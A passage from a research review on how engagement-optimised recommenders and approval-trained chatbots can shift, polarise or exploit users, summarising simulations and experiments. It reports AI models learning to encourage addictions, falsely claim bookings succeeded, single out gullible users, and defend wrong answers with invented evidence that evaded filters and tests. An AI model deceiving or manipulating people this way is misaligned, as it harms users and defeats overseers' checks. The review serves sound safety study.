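After each choice, the simulated user's preference can change, following a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences for convenience. She expects future feeds to resemble the most common content in the present one, and tends to move towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy, while giving some weight to the preferences she already has. A recommender can therefore shift her towards a new preference by filling her feed with content that matches it.

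The researchers made β depend on the user's position on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. A short calculation shows that if the feed contains equal amounts of everything, a user with a β of 1 picks items worth 0.45 to her on average, while a user with a β of 4 picks items worth 0.86 because she makes fewer stray choices. So a recommender that maximises engagement gains by moving users to 270 degrees. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's hypothesis about predictable users. All the users start near 130 degrees, much closer to the lower peak.

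Carroll and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning method to train two recommenders for engagement, a long-horizon one that took later rewards into account and a myopic one that did not. The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but much less strongly. When users saw a random feed instead, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite peak.

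The table gives the total value of the items that users picked, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The rows differ in whose preferences are used to value the items, and the last two columns add a penalty on preference shifts.

| Scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
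| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The first two rows correspond to real-time and initial reward. The third is a version of natural-shifts reward that uses a random feed as the no-action baseline.

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users picked had an average value of zero when judged by their initial preferences. Since the two recommenders differ in little besides their horizon, the longer horizon very probably explains the gap. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences, so horizon doesn't explain all of the influence.

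Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change preferences. They built in the regions where users are more predictable. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary training method can find a way to make users more predictable when one exists, but not that one exists for real users. The simulated user must also pick something at every step, so she can't lose interest and close the app.

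### Penalising the shift

A recommender incurs the penalty when a user's preferences depart from certain developments defined as safe. Carroll and colleagues used two such *safe shifts*: the preferences stay as they were at the start, or they change as they would have with a random feed. In practice, the penalised objective is the equally weighted sum of the three scores in the table.

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while its score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 per cent, enough to matter to a company that earns its money from engagement, and it leaves the recommender below the myopic one that had no penalty. The chosen items also scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their preferences at the time they chose them (5.28). To some extent,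 then, the recommender was serving tastes that users had moved away from, which is a mild form of lock-in. The paper says that nobody should want a system that actively keeps preferences static, and it combines several scores partly for that reason.

The penalised recommender does well on all three scores together, which is unsurprising because training rewarded it for exactly those scores. It is less clear whether a company could apply the penalty, because two of the three scores depend on preferences it can't see.

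Carroll and colleagues hid the true preferences and the rule that changes them. They generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, which recorded only the feeds and the choices, as a real service could. They trained a neural network on three quarters of these histories to estimate a user's current preferences from her history. The formula for P(x) above then turns the estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network when the predicted choice is wrong, so it learns how preferences change without access to anyone's true preferences.

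On the remaining histories, the network's estimates were nearly as good as the best possible estimates by someone who knew the true rule. They remained good when the researchers gave the network a moderately inaccurate formula for how users choose. The network also reproduced the drift that a random feed causes, although no recommender in its data was completely random. This was not a hard test, because in half of the histories the recommender had shown an even mix of content 80 per cent of the time.

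The researchers then trained recommenders on simulated users generated by the network. Judged by the true preferences, the penalised recommender's three scores totalled 15.52 and the unpenalised one's 3.36. The network's estimates, 15.15 and 7.17, ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised recommender's total at more than twice its true value. The error was largest for the recommender that moved people furthest, presumably because the histories contain few examples of users who had moved that far. An auditor who relied on such a network would probably detect the problem but underestimate its size.

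### Polarising a user to win later clicks

Carroll and colleagues' recommender leads people towards content it will keep showing them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a recommender that gains by showing people things they dislike.

*User tampering* is their term for a recommender changing a user's opinions as part of maximising long-term engagement. They call tampering *learnable* if the recommender could raise its expected reward by influencing the user. The recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The second definition excludes influence that is only a side effect, because the recommender would have behaved the same way without it.

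Their recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. The user has a separate probability of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
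| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These probabilities change only when a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposite side. The simulation then multiplies her probability of clicking on her own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They describe their version as greatly simplified.

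The recommender learns by *Q-learning*, which uses experience to estimate the total future reward of each action in each situation. Its only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked on. Commercial systems usually combine Q-learning with neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simpler version because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural version might have settled on a good, harmless policy even if a better one that tampers was available.

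With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, though these users rarely click on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect, it settled on centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisans who were not in its training, such as one who clicked on half of all left-wing articles and 5 per cent of the others.

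Some arithmetic shows how little influence this strategy needs. If the recommender shows the strong-left user one right-wing article at the start instead of a left-wing one, it loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose this multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by p. The other 29 recommendations then gain 0.4(p − 1) clicks each, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if

29 × 0.4(p − 1) > 0.3, which means p > 1.026.

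An increase of less than 3 per cent is enough over 30 articles, but over 5 articles it would have to be 19 per cent. Whether a real news feed could gain this way therefore depends on how large the backlash is in real readers and how long they stay, both of which the simulation assumes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude baseline that chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. It earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. They find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a policy that doesn't exploit tampering did about as well. But the baseline also polarises partisans, by accident, because its ten random recommendations include 3.3 articles from the opposing side on average. A cleaner comparison would be a recommender that knew the strong-left user's politics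 and showed her only left-wing articles, which would get an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks.

The manipulation in this model also looks different from the kind Russell feared, in which feeds push people towards extremes. This recommender polarises a partisan by showing her articles from the other side. If opposing articles don't cause a backlash in real readers, the same sequence would give them a fairly balanced mix and get few clicks.

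### How a myopic learner can act on a long-term incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that attempts to make a recommender myopic can fail even when its developers set the weight on future rewards to zero. Myopia is an obvious precaution because the longer horizon caused most of the harm in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

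*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users want or who its users are. Driving away people who are hard to predict raises average accuracy just as well as altering their tastes would. The incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* from a learner if no amount of training would teach the learner to act on it. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive, because the benefits of the shift arrive later and the learner doesn't count them.

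Developers often add a second layer of selection to ordinary training. In *population-based training*, many copies of a system learn in parallel, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. A copy whose earlier actions happened to improve its surroundings will score well and be duplicated, even though it did not plan ahead.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

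| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but makes the next step a full point worse. A truly myopic learner should always defect, and the designers want to see this because it means the learner is ignoring its effect on its own future. Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate instead, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections. A second test, of prediction, gave a similar result. Learners came to make worse guesses about one quantity, which made another easier to predict later.

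The researchers identified two causes. One is that selection can act on results over several steps, which lengthens the horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that added up the rewards of each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The other is that cooperation tends to coincide with good scores, because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. This correlation led to cooperation even without a second layer of learning. A Q-learning agent that gave no weight to the future ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It tended to repeat its last move, so most of its defections followed other defections and earned −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0. Without a specially arranged starting point, however, the agent always learned to defect.

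Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article makes them more interested in that type, and readers who like what they see visit more often. The recommender is a small network trained only to predict which article a reader will click on. Adding population-based training made it accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster, and their interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

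Here too the researchers built the drift into the simulation, and the results depended on readers' loyalty changing faster than their interests. The experiment tests whether the extra layer of selection increases the drift. It is a good test because the runs with and without population-based training used the same measure of success and matching random seeds. A company that tries out several myopic recommenders and keeps whichever has the best engagement after three months adds a similar layer of selection by hand. It would have far fewer candidates to choose from, so the effect could be much weaker, and the experiments don't cover that case.

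Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from a learner's actions goes to the next learner to arrive. In the tests this brought unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some small populations. It didn't work in the news service, where readers drifted about as fast and as far as before under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies had become different, so that the best recommendations for one group of readers were no longer the best for another. Real groups of users also differ, so the same problem would probably arise in practice.

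### Drift without any incentive

Even if developers could hide the incentive perfectly, a recommender could still change people by giving them what they like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this with a user who has a numerical interest in each of 100 items. An interest of 0 means she clicks half the time she sees the item, and an interest of 1 means she clicks 73 per cent of the time. Each click changes her interest in the item by a small amount specific to that item, and each time she ignores the item, her interest changes by the same amount in the other direction.

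For an item where the amount is 0.01 and her interest is 1, the average change per showing is

0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.0046.

If her interest is −1, it falls by 0.0046 on average instead, so mild liking tends to grow into strong liking, and mild dislike into strong dislike. Jiang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, her interest in any item she sees infinitely often eventually grows or falls without limit. A recommender that keeps showing the item can control only how fast this happens.

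The simulation compared five recommenders, each of which showed a simulated user five items at a time for 5,000 steps. One, called the oracle, had exact data on the user's interests and showed the five items she currently liked most. Another, the optimal oracle, showed the five items in which her interest was growing fastest, which maximises clicks in the long run. Two standard learning algorithms learned her interests by trial and error, and the fifth recommender picked items at random. The optimal oracle changed her interests fastest by far, followed by the oracle, the learning algorithms and then random choice. With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and her strongest interests quickly narrowed to five.

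The oracle is myopic, so the narrowing it causes does not come from planning. The gap between it and the optimal oracle shows the added effect of planning for long-term clicks.

Even the random feed slowly changed the user. Carroll and colleagues' penalty treats development under a random feed as natural, so in a world like Jiang and colleagues', it would treat some of the feed's effect as natural.

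Jiang and colleagues recommend continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no item has to appear too often. When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, the random recommender and both learning algorithms no longer drove the user's interests to extremes, but the two oracles still did. A little randomness can also speed up the drift, as small errors in the oracle's knowledge did by leading it to items that the user could become keener on. The model treats each item and each user separately, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, which recommends items to one person based on what similar people liked.

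Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop that separation between items. They represent a person's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1, and measure how much she likes the item by p·q, the cosine of the angle between them. After she sees it, her new preferences point in the direction of

p + η(p·q)q,

where η is a positive number that measures how impressionable she is. She moves towards things she likes and away from things she dislikes.

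Suppose η is 0.1 and a recommender repeatedly shows her an item 60 degrees from her tastes, so that her liking for it starts at 0.5. By Dean and Morgenstern's formula, her liking rises to 0.97 after 20 showings. To maximise her ratings in this model, the recommender only needs to find something she mildly likes and keep showing it, because her tastes will move towards it. If it instead picks the available item closest to each person's tastes, people with slightly different tastes all converge on the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

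They also show how to avoid this. If a person's tastes lie halfway between two genres, each 30 degrees away, a recommender that always shows one genre will pull her tastes all the way to it. If it shows each at random with equal probability, the pulls balance and her tastes stay roughly where they were. The general result requires that the available items suitably surround her tastes and that she becomes less impressionable over time. When the recommender doesn't know her tastes, it must first infer them from her reactions, and the items it shows her to do this also change her tastes.

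Keeping the user's tastes stationary lowers her ratings. In the example with two genres, her rating for each item stays at 0.87 (the cosine of 30 degrees), whereas with a single repeated genre it climbs towards 1. A company that compared the two policies by average rating would therefore choose the one that changes her tastes. Keeping her tastes stationary also risks lock-in.

All these models assume that preferences reinforce themselves, but Dean and Morgenstern point out that boredom has the opposite effect, making people want something less as they see more of it. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) presents models of three psychological effects. In mere exposure, people come to like what they often see. In operant conditioning, rewards and disappointments strengthen or weaken a habit. In hedonic adaptation, people get used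 to a pleasure and it fades. The models behaved differently in simulation, so a prediction about what a feed will do to people depends heavily on which effect is strongest in them, which simulations can't determine.

### Language models as simulated users

Recent simulations often use a language model as the simulated user, in place of hand-written rules. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model turns a real person's record of past interactions into a first-person profile of their interests, habits and reasons for buying. The model then chooses from a recommender's lists in repeated cycles, with a short-term memory of its recent choices and the reasons for them. The profile is meant to stay recognisably that person's while the simulated user's behaviour changes with what it is shown.

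A user simulated by a language model can respond to the content of an article or a product description, which a user represented by a vector or a list of click probabilities can't. But the real records cover only the time before the simulation begins. After that, any change in the user's tastes comes from the language model's prediction of how such a person would change. No researcher has written a rule for these changes that others could inspect and dispute, as they can with Kasirzadeh and Evans's backlash rule. The simulation also has no number that records what the user truly wants, so this approach loses much of the advantage that simulation had over studying real people.

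Designers of these simulators usually give each user preferences, which should determine what she engages with, and an activity level, which should determine only how long she browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that the two don't stay separate during simulation, and that the interference distorts evaluations based on the user's satisfaction. This could mislead anyone who uses such simulators to look for preference shifts. A simulated user's reported satisfaction may differ between two runs because of her assigned activity level, even though neither recommender has changed what she wants. The problem becomes more serious if developers also use the simulator's responses to improve the recommender. RecoWorld, another system the paper describes, already works roughly this way. Its simulated users signal states such as boredom, and the recommender adapts to them.

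## Language models trained on approval from simulated users and human raters

A language model can also play the user when researchers train a chatbot. The simulated user reads and rates each reply, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of reply that earned high ratings. Researchers can then see whether a chatbot that starts out well behaved learns to win approval by influencing people, without being told to.

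*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. It examines *gameable feedback*, which is approval that a chatbot can win by harming or misleading the person who gives it. For example, a smoker trying to quit gives gameable feedback if she rates a chatbot highly for telling her that one cigarette won't matter.

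### Training on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users in thousands of new situations.
2. A language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
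3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An update makes the chatbot more likely to reply as it did in the first group and less likely to reply as it did in the second.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings, divided into 28 narrower ones. The therapy setting, for example, covered 12 problems, including gambling, theft and violence.

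| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to carry on with a harmful habit, and rewards support for it | Encourage the habit |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals her political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |
| Bookings | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the plan |
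| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks and encourage it |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it gave some bad advice and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Early trials with a different method, which trained the model only to imitate the best-rated conversations, produced similar results more slowly.

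The experiment can't show how common such behaviour would be in practice. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they describe parts of the set-up as unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They tested whether approval training can overcome a model's safety training, and in these settings it did.

### Which settings involve changing the user?

The therapy conversations contain the most alarming replies but provide little evidence about changing people. One simulated user is a pharmacist with a gambling addiction who thinks of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and tells her how to keep anyone from noticing. But she had already suggested the theft and asked for permission. In the notation of the job example, she already rates the encouraging reply highly in her starting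 state θ₀, so the chatbot gains nothing more by changing her. The same is true of the political conversations, where the chatbot agrees with views the user already holds.

A real person undecided about a theft might well be swayed by such a reply. But the simulated therapy and political conversations end after one reply, so there is no record of what the user wanted afterwards.

The advice setting provides more direct evidence, because the user hasn't decided what to do. In one conversation, an organ transplant patient wonders whether to skip a dose of the medication that stops his body from rejecting the organ. The trained chatbot suggests that he give himself a break. He skips the dose and reports that he felt liberated, and the chatbot congratulates him. Training greatly increased how often simulated users took the harmful action.

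The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which tended to raise the ratings they gave later in the conversation. The reward for influence was therefore an assumption, like Bob's score of 100 for conspiracy theories, and the experiment tested whether the chatbot would learn to obtain it during training. To simulate each user's decision, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely the user was to act, and the program chose at random with that probability. So the chatbot learned wording that GPT-4o-mini predicted would sway people, but real people may respond differently.

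In the booking setting, the chatbot learned both of the wrong actions from the job example. Users gave low ratings when it admitted that the booking had failed. It learned to tell them falsely that they had a ticket, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, which could weaken their wish to travel. The error messages sometimes included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after a failure, which may have made it easier for the chatbot to discover the tactic of discouraging users from travelling.

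Williams and colleagues speak of "gaming" feedback rather than "tampering" because they think tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user, such as a change in her values. They show that a chatbot can learn to shift simulated users' decisions and beliefs within a conversation, but they don't show a lasting change in preferences.

### Harming only the users who reward it

Most people in therapy would presumably not approve of a chatbot encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users gave gameable feedback, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see notes that described users in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and those in the second as independent.

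Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat nearly everyone else properly. After this training, the researchers gave it two almost identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. In the profile where Mateo was open to feedback, the chatbot praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. In the profile where he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and ought to fear him more.

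A short calculation shows why the notes matter. Suppose a harmful reply gains g points with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else, and let p be the probability that this user is gameable. The harmful reply raises the expected rating if

p·g > (1 − p)·l.

If 2 per cent of users are gameable and the chatbot can't tell them apart, g would have to be more than 49 times as large as l. Now suppose the notes contain a clue that appears for 90 per cent of gameable users and 1 per cent of the others. Among users with the clue, p is

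(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65,

so with those users the harmful reply pays even if g and l are equal.

The clue that identifies gameable users need not relate to vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described users as gullible, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described that way. In another version, all users began identically, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

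In a summary post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable users matters more than their share of all users. A model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. If the same holds for gameable users, a large service could have enough of them for a model to learn to single them out, even if they were well under 2 per cent of its customers.

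A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training on raters' judgements can only teach it to exploit weaknesses that most raters share. Users reveal much more about themselves, especially to a product that remembers earlier conversations. Companies want this information to personalise their products, but it also makes it possible to target individual users' weaknesses.

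### Safety data, filters and tests that missed the problem

As a precaution, Williams and colleagues mixed two public datasets of safe behaviour into the training data, but this had little effect, even when the safe examples made up as much as three quarters of the total.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

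In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour. According to the post, it learned from the remaining conversations, in which slightly more indulgent replies earned slightly higher ratings, and then extended the pattern to even more indulgent replies. By the end of therapy training, the filter was rejecting nearly every conversation. Removing every plainly harmful example may therefore not be enough if the remaining examples still reward small steps towards harmful behaviour.

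In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect the problem. One user wants a weekend pass to a film festival but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring. After ordinary approval training, the chatbot invents ticket details. With the filter, it stops lying but agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests she try a shorter film or a trailer first. A ban on false statements has the same result in the job example. The filtered chatbot is also harder to catch, because someone who has lost interest in a festival has no reason to complain, whereas a traveller with no ticket eventually finds out.

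Standard tests did not reliably reveal the change either. One test measures sycophancy by how far a model's quiz answers shift when the user hints at what she believes. The original model scored 0.14, where higher is worse. The score rose to 0.21 after therapy training in which every user was gameable. When 2 per cent were gameable, it was 0.13, although the chatbot now encouraged drug use and violence among those users. With added safety data, it fell to 0.06, below the original score, even though the model still behaved harmfully in the therapy conversations.

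The tests missed the targeted behaviour partly because they contained no gullible users. In the discussion under their post, the researchers guessed that adding the relevant character traits to the test questions would raise the scores considerably. A company could run such tests using the notes its product keeps about real users, but it would think to do so only if it already knew that targeting was possible.

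### Wrong answers that convince real people

Simulated users may reward things that people would not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem by having people judge the trained models' answers. They also used tasks with known correct answers, so they could tell when people approved a wrong answer.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it. The 35 reading evaluators were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Evaluators earned more for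 correct judgments.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B using two automatic scorers built to imitate human ratings. One scorer was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few ratings to build a scorer for programming, so they rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, which roughly matches how their evaluators checked programs.

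| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the first scorer, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

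In the programming task, the evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's errors were harder to detect. In the reading task, the original model's bad arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained model defended wrong answers consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. In the programming task, the trained model wrote programs that were hard to follow but passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The original model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent but failed the first test its evaluator wrote.

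When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of answers that seemed correct, accuracy improved and the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The models therefore probably learned to mislead from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Of the two experiments, this one gives stronger evidence that approval training can change what real people believe. The training corresponds to final reward. The influence was also clearly bad for the evaluators, who came away with false beliefs and smaller payments. But those beliefs were about a passage or a program, and nobody's preferences had to change. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. In the programming task, the reward came from automatic tests rather than ratings.

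### What later work adds

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Raters' bias towards agreement enters the learned reward, and optimisation then amplifies it. The paper proves that sycophancy increases when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rewarded answers that the model already gives. In tests across several models and datasets, this imbalance predicted the direction in which a model's behaviour changed.

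The standard formula for this type of training shows how strong the effect can be. If π₀(y) is the probability of an answer y before training and r(y) is its reward, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β determines how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its answers, and flattery earns one point more than honesty. With β at 1, the best policy flatters her in 40 per cent of answers. With β at 0.5 the figure is 65 per cent, and with β at 0.25 it is 93 per cent. A slight bias in the ratings can therefore produce a large change in behaviour, and developers could look for the imbalance before they train.

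Training on approval does not always lead to flattery, because the outcome depends on which answers raters favour. When it does, the raters' existing preferences can explain the flattery without assuming that anyone's preferences change. Testing whether flattery then changes the people who receive it requires experiments on people.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines influence in the opposite direction, from users to the model. It shows that one ordinary user can alter a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and votes. The user gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears. After training on these votes, the model repeats the claim to other people. Unlike the gullible patients in the therapy setting, these users are deliberate attackers. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a small group's feedback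 can shape a model used by millions. It is also relevant to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

Williams, Wen and their colleagues trained open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 27 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user believes. If so, greater ability would make targeting easier. But developers have also improved safety training and learned to look for sycophancy, so the 2024 results can't be used to estimate rates for current products.

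### Does the chatbot want approval?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward reshapes a network during training by strengthening whatever processes led to the rewarded behaviour, and that the finished system need not care about reward at all. On this view, training a chatbot on ratings does not imply that it wants high ratings and manipulates people to get them.

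Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A system trained to fetch pizza would qualify if it would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. He doesn't expect common training methods to produce such systems. On his view, the chatbot that encouraged the pharmacist may simply have learned to encourage people who sound like her, and would do the same if nobody were rating it.

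Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Williams and colleagues asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying. A few wrote openly about exploiting the user, and one wrote about wanting to keep a patient coming back to therapy. Far more often, the chatbots argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. When told in one prompt that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, the chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and the researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations. We therefore can't tell from these texts whether the model had a goal.

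Turner's objection may well be right about these chatbots, but a chatbot can influence users without wanting anything. In the formula above, flattery becomes more common because it has a higher reward, and no term represents a wish for approval. Similarly, if discouraging a traveller earns better ratings than admitting that a booking failed, training will make discouragement more common, whether or not the chatbot represents her ratings or her state of mind. An influence incentive, as defined earlier, is a property of the objective, not a motive inside the system.

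The objection matters more for predicting what a chatbot will do in new situations. A chatbot that discourages bookings out of habit should keep doing so even when a user would reward honesty. If it aimed at approval instead, it would be honest with that user, and would look for new ways to please users when the old ones stopped working. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained to give harmful advice also lied about bookings, which it had not been trained to do. That could be because it had learned a general aim of winning approval, or because training had weakened its earlier standards in general.

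Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from reward, such as the one Wen and colleagues used, and excludes systems that search for high-reward actions each time they act. One commenter on the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* gives the example of game-playing programs like AlphaGo, which combine learned habits with a search that maximises reward directly, and expects AI systems to develop in that direction. A chatbot would be such a system if it simulated a user's reactions to several replies and sent the one it predicted she would rate highest, and no one would need to train it to influence her.

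Neither experiment tested influence that builds up slowly. The simulated conversations had at most two rated replies, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged a single answer. Under real-time reward, converting Bob to conspiracy theories increases total reward only over three steps or more. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two. They expect influence to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve, since a chatbot could then be rewarded for an early reply that changes how a user rates every later reply.

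## Field experiments on deployed recommender systems

Unlike the chatbots in those short training experiments, recommender systems have served the same people for years. Researchers can randomly give some users a different feed and compare them with the rest. Each experiment raises the question of whether the ranking changed what people want or believe and, if so, whether that change raised the measure the system was optimising.

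A feed may get more clicks while its readers' politics shift, even if all the extra clicks come from better-chosen posts. In the algebra of the job example, the whole gain would then be in the first bracket, and the political shift would be a side effect. The objective rewards changing readers only if they click more *because* they have changed. Most researchers have measured attitudes carefully and engagement as a secondary outcome, so their experiments mainly test whether a feed changes attitudes, rather than whether those changes increase clicks.

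### Experiments that found little or no change in attitudes

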